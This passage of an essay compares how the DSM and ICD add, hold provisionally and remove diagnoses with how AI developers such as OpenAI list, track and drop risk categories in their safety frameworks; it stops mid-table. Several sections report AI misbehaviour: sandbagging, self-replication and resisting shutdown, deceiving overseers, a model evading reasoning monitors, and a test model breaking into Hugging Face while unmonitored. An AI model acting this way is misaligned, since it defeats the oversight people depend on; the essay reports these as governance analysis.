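Spitzer's concern about the falling standard was reasonable, but the old and new figures are not really comparable. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians could choose their partners, and some pairs sat in on the same interview, so they heard the same answers and could agree more easily. The criteria for major depression barely changed between DSM-IV and DSM-5, so the lower kappa in the later trials is probably due more to the tougher test than to worse criteria. It still suggests that psychiatrists diagnose depression inconsistently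 in practice.

The association did not apply a single cut-off for agreement. The editors dropped mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, because it had no measurable agreement. But they kept major depression and generalised anxiety, and they admitted disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with severe temper outbursts, with an agreement score of 0.25. Keeping depression is easy to defend, because removing it would have disrupted treatment, insurance and decades of research. That defence doesn't apply to a new category, so the editors must have given more weight to other reasons when they admitted the children's disorder.

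### Conditions for further study

DSM-5 has a section for conditions that the editors thought promising but not ready. It contained eight in 2013, including internet gaming disorder and caffeine use disorder. Each has proposed criteria so that researchers in different places can study the same condition, but the American Psychiatric Association does not intend doctors to use them for formal diagnosis.

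The DSM's provisional section began as an appendix to DSM-III-R in 1987. Premenstrual dysphoric disorder entered that appendix under another name and became a full diagnosis 26 years later, in 2013. Binge-eating disorder took 19 years. Other candidates never became full diagnoses. For example, DSM-IV dropped "self-defeating personality disorder" altogether. A provisional section therefore also lets editors reject a category after people have had a chance to study it.

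Prolonged grief disorder was accepted more quickly. Some bereaved people continue to yearn intensely for the dead person long after most others have begun to recover. Researchers had to show that this was more than ordinary grief or a form of depression. Prigerson, Horowitz and colleagues (2009), in *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, analysed data from 291 bereaved people interviewed up to three times in the two years after the death. The study provided what Robins and Guze called follow-up evidence, because people who met the proposed criteria after six to twelve months were more likely to have suicidal thoughts and difficulty functioning later.

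A rival group of researchers had its own criteria. The editors of DSM-5 combined elements of both sets, called the result "persistent complex bereavement disorder" and put it in the section for further study. WHO accepted prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11 while the American version was still provisional. Prigerson and others then proposed the disorder through the association's new portal, supporting the revised criteria with data from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. It became a full diagnosis in the DSM-5 text revision of March 2022.

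Under the DSM, an adult can now be diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder if the death happened at least a year ago and they have had intense yearning or preoccupation nearly every day for the past month, along with at least three of eight other symptoms. The grief must also clearly exceed what is normal in their culture. These conditions partly address critics' fear that doctors would treat mourning as an illness. WHO's ICD requires only six months since the death, so the two manuals will identify slightly different groups of people.

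The provisional criteria had been stricter in one respect, requiring at least six symptoms from a list of twelve as well as yearning or a similar core symptom. The editors could replace them fairly easily because no national statistics or insurance rules depended on them. In the meantime, doctors could still record the condition, because DSM-5 named it as an example under "other specified trauma- and stressor-related disorder".

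### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

OpenAI made a similar division in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A tracked category is one that the company measures for each major release and prepares safeguards for. To qualify, OpenAI says, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: there are tests, or OpenAI can build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
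- Severe: the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, meaning mass casualties or enormous economic damage.
- Net new: people could not already cause it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

None of these criteria corresponds to WHO's frequency test. That is reasonable, since tracking biological risks is meant to help prevent AI-assisted epidemics, and a company can't wait for a series of them before it starts. Without past cases, it has to rely on a causal argument. The "net new" criterion resembles WHO's question about how coders would file a disease without a new category, since both involve comparing an outcome with what would happen otherwise.

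The requirement that tests closely follow the potential for harm is mainly about validity, and none of the five criteria is about reliability. OpenAI could have two teams independently judge the same models against a draft threshold and calculate kappa. The number of models would be small, which was also a problem for some diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials, but even a rough result would show whether the wording was clear enough to use. The criteria also include nothing like continuity, so losing a series of past results does not count against removing a category.

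The last criterion excludes some serious harms by design. If millions of people slowly became dependent on chatbots, the damage might be large, but it would probably be neither sudden nor beyond remedy. OpenAI could not make this dependence a tracked category, but it could address it through other policies, as it said it would with persuasion.

Capabilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become research categories. OpenAI named five in April 2025 and gave a potential response to each:

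| Research category | What it covers | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests from how it would in real use | Use testing methods that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
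| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Show that safeguards still hold if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone to create or obtain such a weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

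OpenAI commits to studying how harm could occur in each of its research categories, improving the tests and publishing summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the evidence justifies a change. The research categories go further than the DSM's provisional section in one way, because they can affect what the company does with a model.

OpenAI has not yet published a version 3. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would change the framework to cover training as well as release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a further framework for documenting the safety of training runs. But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has sections for the same three tracked categories. OpenAI rated both models in the card,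 Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra as High for self-improvement.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, focused mainly on weapons of mass destruction and models that could survive and replicate on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced replication as a threshold with the ability to automate AI research. It also listed cyber operations as the only entry in what was effectively a provisional tier of capabilities to investigate, explaining that neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear.

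Google DeepMind began in May 2024 with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control, in February 2025, and harmful manipulation that September. The three companies now treat several of the same risks quite differently:

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked since 2023 | Placed under investigation in October 2024 | Threshold since May 2024 |
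| Automated AI research | Tracked separately since April 2025 | Threshold since October 2024 | Threshold since May 2024 |
| Deception or sabotage by models | Research categories since April 2025 | Category added in February 2026 | Added in February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category since April 2025 | Removed in February 2026 | Covered with chemical and biological weapons since February 2025 |

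The differences more likely come from what each company requires of a category than from private test results. Private results may explain some of them, but the companies can all read the same public literature on nuclear weapons, and they have reached three different answers. OpenAI has at least published its requirements, so an outsider can argue that it has applied them wrongly. Anthropic's removal of nuclear risks is harder to challenge in this way, because the policy that removed them did not explain why.

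### Must a risk be measurable?

The measurability criterion can be circular. Researchers build tests for risks that somebody takes seriously, and a place on a company's list is one of the main signs that somebody does. A new risk may therefore lack the test it needs to become a category because it isn't already a category. WHO avoids this problem by giving identifiers to diseases that have no category.

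OpenAI stopped tracking the risk from nuclear weapons partly because the relevant expertise is classified. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Without access to classified expertise, it is hard to design a good test for this risk, but that difficulty does not make the risk smaller.

Sandbagging is an even bigger problem, since a model that is good at it will defeat the tests for every other risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A strict measurability rule would make this kind of risk hardest to add just as it became more serious.

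There is still a good case for the criterion. A threshold can oblige a company to halt development, and a company that cannot tell whether a model has reached it will have to guess. Anthropic was close to that position with its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Vague categories also let a company say it is tracking a danger without committing to anything an outsider could check.

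But waiting for exact definitions also has a disadvantage. The epidemiologist Major Greenwood, quoted by WHO, compared the purist who won't use medical statistics until the categories are exact to the peasant in Horace who waits for the river to flow away so he can cross.

The usual compromise is a provisional tier, such as the DSM's conditions for further study or OpenAI's research categories. In the Eticas taxonomy, Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade risks as "established" or "emerging", and the agentic AI category is graded as emerging. An auditor can then report a problem with an AI agent under that category, and readers can see from the grade that the evidence for the category is less settled.

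This answers the objection to naming a new risk, but does less to ensure that anyone acts on the risk. By November 2026, nineteen months after OpenAI created its five research categories, none had become a tracked category. Nineteen months is a short time for the DSM, but it spans several generations of AI models.

A more troubling incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI had warned of a very similar case in its 2025 framework, in which a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing or monitoring and so make all the other risks harder to control. Yet the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI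 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Cybersecurity was already a tracked category, so the provisional tier was not the only cause. Listing the danger did not ensure that anyone was watching for it. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. The requirement depends on a model's overall capability, so it applies even when nobody has a good test for the specific risk. It provides some cover for unmeasured risks before a category is ready, roughly as "other specified" did for patients with prolonged grief.

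OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice does, but it describes the approach as exploratory and sets no capability levels. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind also added its manipulation threshold while it was still working out how to measure the risk. So a company can name a risk, and take some precautions against it, before it has a test. It needs a test when it wants a particular result to trigger a particular duty, so measurability makes more sense as a condition for setting that trigger than for listing the risk.

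A provisional tier can also be misused. The DSM's section for further study is usually for conditions new to the manual, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into its research tier from its tracked categories. A company could move an inconvenient risk in the same way and truthfully say that it was still studying it. WHO's continuity test would count against such a move. An AI company could likewise keep an established category in force until it had evidence that the danger had fallen. Difficulty in measuring the danger would not count as such evidence.

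## What depends on a category and who presses to change it

People seldom try to move a disease or a risk from one list to another unless something depends on where it is listed, and in medicine a great deal does. American insurers use ICD codes for billing. They also use the DSM's descriptions and criteria when they reimburse psychiatric care (Oquendo and colleagues, *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, 2026). In the Netherlands, according to *From diagnosis to dialogue*, people need a DSM classification to have their mental health care reimbursed, to get extra time in exams or to qualify for subsidised assisted living. Drug companies have an interest too, because some insurers pay for a medicine only when regulators have approved it for the patient's DSM diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *DSM-5-TR* (2026) criticises this practice.

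A diagnosis can also do harm. Time's *An Instant Cure* reported gay Americans' complaint in the early 1970s that the label of mental disorder had long been used to deny them housing, jobs, child custody and immigration rights. Some patients therefore campaign to have their condition added to the manual, and others to have it removed. A few groups want both, because they need the treatment but don't want the stigma.

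### Homosexuality

The first DSM, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), American psychiatrists mostly ignored research suggesting that it was not a disorder. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. The psychiatrists who saw homosexuality as an illness relied largely on reports about their patients, so they were unlikely to meet gay people who were well.

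Gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association began to invite some of them to speak. At the 1972 meeting, a gay psychiatrist named John Fryer appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" and described the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced in their profession. Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, then reviewed the other disorders in the manual and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality often caused neither.

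On December 15, 1973, the association's Board of Trustees voted to remove the diagnosis. The vote was unanimous apart from two abstentions, according to Alturi's *Behind the movement that brought homosexuality and psychiatry's power to a vote*. Accounts differ on what led to the vote. Drescher writes that the Nomenclature Committee, the scientific body responsible for the question, agreed with Spitzer. But *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) reports that Spitzer bypassed that committee because he did not expect to win there, and sought support from three other committees.

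Psychoanalysts who opposed the change collected 234 signatures and forced a referendum of the members. The APA Foundation, in *APA official ballot for amendments referendum*, gives the count:

| Vote in the 1974 referendum | Ballots |
|---|---|
| For the Board's decision | 5,854 |
| Against it | 3,810 |
| Abstentions | 367 |
| Total | 10,031 |

The usual figure of 58% in favour includes abstentions in the total. Without them it is 61%. Opponents later claimed that only a quarter of the members had voted, but Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, put the number of eligible voters at 17,910, which makes the turnout 56%. The eight psychiatrists in Kihss's report wanted a new vote because an outside campaign group had conceived and paid for a letter, signed by leading members of the association, that urged colleagues to support the Board.

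The association's own newspaper, Psychiatric News, concedes in *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* that critics of psychiatry spent decades citing the referendum as proof that psychiatrists decide what is an illness by majority vote. Drescher replies that the people who wanted to keep the diagnosis asked for the vote, and that members voted on whether to uphold the Board's decision and, by extension, the scientific process behind it.

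Both the activists and the analysts who treated homosexuality as an illness had an interest in the result. But the activists' pressure made the association examine evidence it had neglected for more than a decade. Interested parties can be right, and a procedure that excluded everyone with a stake would have left the old category in place for longer.

The Board replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. DSM-III renamed this "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in 1980. Drescher calls both diagnoses political compromises that did not meet the manual's own definition of a disorder. They also gave therapists a reason to keep trying to convert gay patients and presumably a diagnosis to put on the insurance claim. The association deleted ego-dystonic homosexuality in 1987.

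WHO did not remove homosexuality itself until 1990, when it approved ICD-10, and it kept a group of related diagnoses that included "ego-dystonic sexual orientation". A WHO working group reviewed these diagnoses for ICD-11 and published its reasoning in *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* (Cochran, Drescher and colleagues, 2014). The working group searched three research databases and found no publications on two of the diagnoses. The latest peer-reviewed reference to ego-dystonic homosexuality dated from 1995. Gay and bisexual patients did report more distress than other people, but research linked this to rejection and discrimination, and the ICD already had a rule against treating conflict with society alone as a mental disorder. The working group recommended deleting all the related diagnoses, and the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 without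 them in 2019, more than 45 years after the Board's vote.

### Rett syndrome and gender incongruence

Removing a diagnosis can also take something away from patients. Rett syndrome mostly affects girls. In early childhood they begin to lose their ability to communicate and withdraw from other people, so at first they can seem autistic. The editors of DSM-IV added the syndrome to the autism section in 1994. Little was known about it then, and Fred Volkmar, one of the editors, recalled in The Transmitter's *Reclassification of Rett syndrome diagnosis stirs concerns* that including it somewhere had seemed better than leaving it out.

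Researchers then discovered that mutations in a single gene, MECP2, cause the syndrome. The committee preparing DSM-5 decided to remove the syndrome, arguing that the DSM defines disorders by behaviour and should not list a disease with a specific known cause. It also noted that the severe autistic features last for only a short part of a patient's life. Huda Zoghbi, a neurologist and geneticist, thought the first argument went too far, because it would also require the editors to remove every form of autism if scientists found genetic causes for them all.

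Parents worried about services, since some had found that being on the autism spectrum helped their daughters get speech therapy and special education. Other people thought the autism label was an obstacle. In a 2007 survey, three-quarters of an international group of Rett researchers said the syndrome should not be defined primarily as a form of autism. The group concluded that more attention to its other features would help patients get physical therapy. Committee members tried to reassure the parents that a girl who met the criteria for autism could still receive that diagnosis, with a note that it was associated with Rett syndrome.

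The reassurance was only partly justified. Oquendo and colleagues report that after the removal some American insurers began refusing to cover the psychiatric symptoms of Rett syndrome, but do not give a number. The committee had been deciding what kind of condition belongs in the DSM, while these insurers were using the manual as a list of what psychiatrists treat. Oquendo chairs the committee planning the next edition, and she and her colleagues fear that the same could happen with Alzheimer's disease as its biology becomes clearer.

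WHO faced a similar choice over transgender people and avoided some of the harm. ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. ICD-11 replaced it with "gender incongruence", a marked and persistent mismatch between the gender a person experiences and the sex assigned at birth, and put it in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. WHO reasoned that the condition is not a mental disorder and that calling it one adds to the stigma. It kept a category because health systems often require a diagnosis before they pay for hormones or surgery.

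Part of the evidence came from Mexico City, where Rebeca Robles and colleagues interviewed 250 transgender adults for the ICD revision. They reported in 2016 that rejection and violence predicted the participants' distress, but gender incongruence itself did not. The case for a category was weaker for young children, who do not receive hormones or surgery. Some transgender health advocates therefore wanted WHO to drop the childhood diagnosis, but WHO kept it.

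The American Psychiatric Association had less room for such a move because its manual mainly lists mental disorders, although DSM-5 also has a chapter for other conditions that may need a clinician's attention. The association replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria", kept the new diagnosis among the disorders, and based it on distress. WHO had more room because the ICD covers all of medicine. The ICD also has codes for people who need advice or treatment without being ill, as Cochran and colleagues point out, so a person can get counselling about sexuality without being diagnosed with a disorder.

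### Gaming disorder

WHO also added gaming disorder to ICD-11, next to gambling disorder. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. DSM-5 had listed a similar condition only in its section for further study.

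In 2017 the games researcher Espen Aarseth and more than twenty other scholars published an open objection to the proposal. They argued that much of the research was poor and that the criteria borrowed too heavily from those for drug use and gambling. Constantly thinking about a game may just reflect a hobby, for example, even though the same preoccupation with heroin would probably indicate a problem. They also disagreed among themselves about whether problem gaming was a disorder in its own right or a way of coping with something else, such as depression. They feared that a formal category would feed a moral panic and stigmatise millions of healthy players.

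John Saunders and colleagues, several of whom had taken part in WHO's expert meetings, answered in the same journal that clinics were already seeing patients whose gaming had ended their schooling or employment. They argued that requiring serious impairment would exclude keen but healthy players. In a further reply in 2018, Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues argued that without a category, these patients would struggle to get treatment and health services would have no reason to provide it.

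Requiring impairment answers the objection about hobbies fairly well in theory. It answers the question about depression less well, because a depressed person who games all day may be just as impaired. More research could settle that question, which is a reason to prefer the DSM's provisional listing, though patients have to wait in the meantime.

Trade associations for games companies, which had money at stake, asked WHO to reconsider. In South Korea the health ministry supported adopting the category, while the culture ministry, which promotes the games industry, opposed it. But doctors who run treatment centres benefit from a recognised diagnosis, and researchers find it easier to get grants to study one. Because both sides had interests, pointing them out did not help anyone decide who was right.

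### Payments to the people who revise the DSM

The DSM's editors have financial interests of their own, some of which researchers have measured. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues (2024) identified 168 people who had served on the panels or the task force for the 2022 text revision. American drug and device companies have to report what they pay to doctors, and a federal database called Open Payments publishes the reports. Davis and colleagues searched it for payments to the 92 contributors who were doctors based in the United States, from 2016 through 2019, the year work on the revision began.

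Of the 92 doctors, 55 (60%) had received payments, which totalled $14.2 million. About 70% of this was research funding, which often pays for a trial at the doctor's hospital and may add little to the doctor's own income. The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding* reports that the 12 people working on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million of the total, including $2.7 million that went to one person. The smallest amount any recipient got was just under $14. Only two of the six task force members received payments, of $196.02 and $792.67, according to Medical Xpress's *Panel members for new psychiatric 'bible' received more than $14M from industry* (2024).

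Payments for giving talks and similar services are probably more worrying. The Hospitalist (2024) reports that 19 panel members received $1.8 million for these. Bernard Lo, a medical ethicist, calls doctors on company speakers' bureaus "basically salespeople" and would bar them from the panels.

The association replied that decision-makers could not have more than $5,000 in industry income. Everyone else had to declare their interests to the association, and a committee looked more closely at text by people whose declarations raised concerns. "Undisclosed" in the study's title therefore means that the association did not publish the declarations, although it had published them for DSM-5.

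None of this shows that a payment changed a diagnosis. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the study, accuses nobody of deliberate wrongdoing and says the payments' effect is impossible to judge because the association did not publish the committees' reasoning. William Narrow, the former research director of DSM-5, says he saw no panel decision made to benefit industry. Outsiders cannot check Cosgrove's suspicion or Narrow's denial.

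Publishing the declarations would be a modest improvement. The association introduced public disclosure for DSM-5, but *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that it had not reduced the conflicts. The share of task force members with industry ties rose from 57% for the previous edition to nearly 70%, according to *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (PLoS Medicine editors, 2012). Drawing on social science experiments, the editors also suggested that disclosure might make bias worse, because a doctor who has declared an interest may feel free to act on it.

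Davis and colleagues want a stronger rule, under which the association would presume that people with industry ties cannot serve. If it could find no independent expert, someone with ties could advise a panel but not make its decisions. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on movement disorders, says it would be hard or impossible to find enough experts without industry ties. Cosgrove answers that every medical discipline has hundreds of such experts.

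Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for DSM-IV, thinks money is the smaller problem. He argues that specialists who have spent their careers on a diagnosis will nearly always want to expand it, even if no company has ever paid them. He would give the final decision to a neutral board with many primary care doctors on it, since they write about 80% of psychiatric prescriptions in the United States.

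### What depends on an AI risk category

In AI, the immediate consequences of a category fall on the developer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework they depend on where the company puts the risk and how capable the model is:

| Status of the risk | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|
| Tracked, model below High | Test each new model that could plausibly reach a threshold |
| Tracked, model at High | Have security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release |
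| Tracked, model at Critical | Also have sufficient safeguards during development, and halt it until the company has specified them |
| Research category | Study the risk and work on tests for it |
| Outside the framework | Nothing under the framework, though other company policies may apply |

These duties can delay a company by months. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in 2026 resulted from the model's cybersecurity rating, and a model with the same abilities in an untracked field would not have triggered a pause. A company that breaks its own published framework may also be fined in California, and a provider whose product falls into one of the EU's high-risk categories takes on many legal duties, some of which legislators have postponed.

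AI risk categories have no close counterpart to patients. A person with a diagnosis may want the category for the care it brings, but an AI company gains little from having its model rated dangerous, apart from a reputation for caution. Most of the people an AI category protects are members of the public who have never heard of it. Organised pressure to keep an AI category is therefore likely to be weaker than the pressure from Rett parents, and it comes mainly from researchers, journalists and campaign groups.

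### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

OpenAI's decision about persuasion is the clearest example. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would be rated Critical for persuasion if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, as Medium for persuasion, the highest level at which the framework then allowed a release.

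On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published version 2 without the category. Persuasion did not even become a research category. The company gave three reasons:

- Its rules already forbade people to use its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations and other misuse.
- Many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI mentioned its work on a technical standard for showing where content comes from, and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.
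- The framework was for severe harm, as OpenAI defined it, and the risks from persuasion did not fit.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as handling persuasion elsewhere. In practice, a model has to pass a test for a tracked risk before release, whereas usage rules and investigations mostly take effect once people are using the model.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes several reactions. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was just seeking revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling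 if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were approaching it. The Medium ratings give her concern some support, but they do not show why OpenAI acted.

An anonymous safety researcher outside the company defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a biological weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

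Mowshowitz made a more detailed criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He accepted the downgrading of nuclear risks but not the removal of persuasion. The framework covers only harms that are instantaneous or beyond remedy, and he took this to be the technical ground for excluding persuasion, since society can usually correct a false belief later. But a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing needed correcting, or even that it was not especially persuasive.

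OpenAI's stated reason was the severity of the harm, and it is right about most propaganda. A campaign that swung an election would be very serious, but it would not kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The argument seems much harder to apply to the old Critical threshold. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests could presumably persuade some people to commit violence or hand over control of important systems. If no such model was in sight, that was a reason to keep the threshold and report that no model had reached it.

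That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

OpenAI's old persuasion category measured how persuasive a model was, so a very good teacher or salesman would score highly on it. Google DeepMind's category requires severe harm, which partly resolves the complaint that persuasion is too vague. OpenAI could have narrowed its category in a similar way.

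Etzioni's suspicion about revenue is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind making the opposite choice to OpenAI's five months later. Both companies earn money from chatbots, and both would lose some if a test for manipulation delayed a release. Commercial interest may still have influenced OpenAI, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

### If a rival releases first

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to change what a category requires without changing the category. Suppose that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in one of OpenAI's tracked categories, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It has to confirm rigorously that the release has happened, and three further conditions apply:

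- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is based on how much harm OpenAI's safeguards would still prevent after a rival's release. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks, while legitimate users are still inconvenienced. Goldman and Kahn describe OpenAI as willing to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because it requires more than a rival's release and says only that OpenAI may relax its level of safeguards.

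The AI critic Gary Marcus saw the clause as a sign of a coming race to the bottom, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that such a race was already speeding up. OpenAI says the third condition is meant to prevent this, but it would not do so reliably. If one developer releases a model with very weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to slightly above that level. A third company with the same clause could then cite either of them to justify lowering its safeguards too. Both companies would be less protective than before, even though they were still more protective than the first developer.

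The first condition should prevent this, since several companies relaxing their safeguards together would probably raise the overall risk. Its weakness is that OpenAI makes the assessment itself, just after a competitor has released a rival product. An outside reviewer would be most useful at that point, but the clause does not call for one.

One merit of the clause is that a model that reaches High stays High, and the company has to announce that it is treating the rating differently. If the company could relax its safeguards only by raising the threshold, it would have a reason to tamper with the definition, and readers could no longer compare the model with earlier ones.

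### Remedies that could carry over

Declarations of interest would help least inside an AI company, since everyone already knows, for example, that OpenAI's executives have an interest in releasing OpenAI's models. They would be more useful from the outsiders whom companies and governments consult, such as academics with grants from a developer, auditors who hope for repeat business and experts who draft codes of practice. Even there, experience with DSM-5 suggests that disclosure alone would not reduce conflicts of interest. Letting people with ties advise but not decide, as Davis and colleagues propose, would do more.

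Frances's point also applies to AI. A researcher who has spent ten years on manipulation or biological weapons will tend to think the risk deserves its own category, and so will an organisation that raises money to work on it. They may be right, as the activists of 1973 were. But a board made up entirely of independent specialists would probably produce a long list of categories.

The practice of publishing reasons transfers to AI much better, because it lets outsiders examine a decision without guessing at anyone's motives. The WHO working group set out what it had searched for, what it had found and which other codes could serve the patients. OpenAI explained where it would deal with persuasion in future, which some companies have not done for the risks they removed, but it did not publish an analysis showing that the risk fell short of severe harm. A page on the most dangerous plausible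 uses, with the results of past tests, would have given Mowshowitz something to check. Some evidence about cyber or biological risks has to stay secret, but that is a poor excuse for withholding evidence about persuasion.

The record of changes also has to be complete. Mowshowitz found gaps in OpenAI's change log and warns readers not to rely on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new version overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

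WHO's treatment of gender incongruence suggests a further remedy, separating the category from some of its consequences. A company that objects to delaying releases because of persuasion risks could keep persuasion as a category, test its models and publish the results, but decide on safeguards under a separate rule. It would then have less reason to delete the category, and researchers would still have a series of results to examine if the risk grew.

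This separation has limits. The people who define a category cannot always control how others use it, as the Rett committee discovered when insurers read the DSM in their own way. If an AI company publishes a worrying score for manipulation, a regulator or a court may attach a consequence to it, and the company may stop publishing such scores as a result. A category with no consequences can also become a way of appearing to act. The separation works best if the company states in advance what result would make it reconsider the safeguards, and if someone outside the product team decides whether a model has reached it.

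## How often to revise and how to handle emergencies

After a committee accepts a change, it has to decide when the change takes effect. WHO lets different parts of ICD-11 change at different speeds and makes an exception for emergencies. The American Psychiatric Association has usually revised the DSM as a whole. AI companies mostly revise their frameworks when they choose.

### ICD-11's four speeds

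WHO has set this schedule for ICD-11:

| What changes | How often |
|---|---|
| Index terms, such as a new synonym for a disease | At any time |
| Detail finer than the five-character codes | Every year |
| Four- and five-character codes, which countries use for international reporting | Every five years |
| Rules for coding deaths and illness | Every ten years |

The code CA40.04, for example, stands for pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. WHO could add a similar six-character code for another bacterium in a yearly update. A country that reports only the first four or five characters would see no change in its figures, because the new code's cases would still be counted under the same shorter code. A change to the shorter code would alter the figures countries send to WHO.

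The coding rules change least often because they can affect every category. A new rule about when to treat pneumonia as the result of another illness would change the totals for pneumonia and every illness that can lead to it. In general, the more results a change affects, the less often WHO allows it. WHO also rates each type of proposal by its likely effect on the statistics. Moving a disease to another chapter counts as a major change, while also listing it in a second chapter for specialists' convenience has no effect.

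Adding a new five-character code can take more than six years in the worst case. A specialist who proposes one in early March has just missed the yearly collection of proposals, so the committees will not start on it for almost twelve months. They decide in October, and the code may then wait up to five years for the next release that can include it. In the meantime, WHO can add the disease to the index so that coders know where to file it.

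A classification that is updated regularly still needs new editions. By 2003, WHO and its collaborating centres could see that ICD-10 would soon need replacing, partly because its structure limited what an update could do. WHO formally began the revision in 2007, and ICD-11 came into effect in 2022.

### COVID-19 and the reserve codes

WHO can break the five-year rule when there is an urgent public health need. It prepared for this in ICD-10 by setting aside codes U00 to U49 for new diseases of uncertain cause. The British NHS's list of these codes, *Codes for special purposes*, includes some with no disease attached, such as "Emergency use of U07.8". Hospitals cannot always add a code to their software quickly, but if an empty one is already there, they can use it as soon as WHO gives it a meaning. The list shows that WHO has used these codes for SARS, Zika, vaping-related disorder and COVID-19.

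WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and CSAC, the committee that oversees changes to the ICD, met the next day to discuss a code. The main steps after that were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
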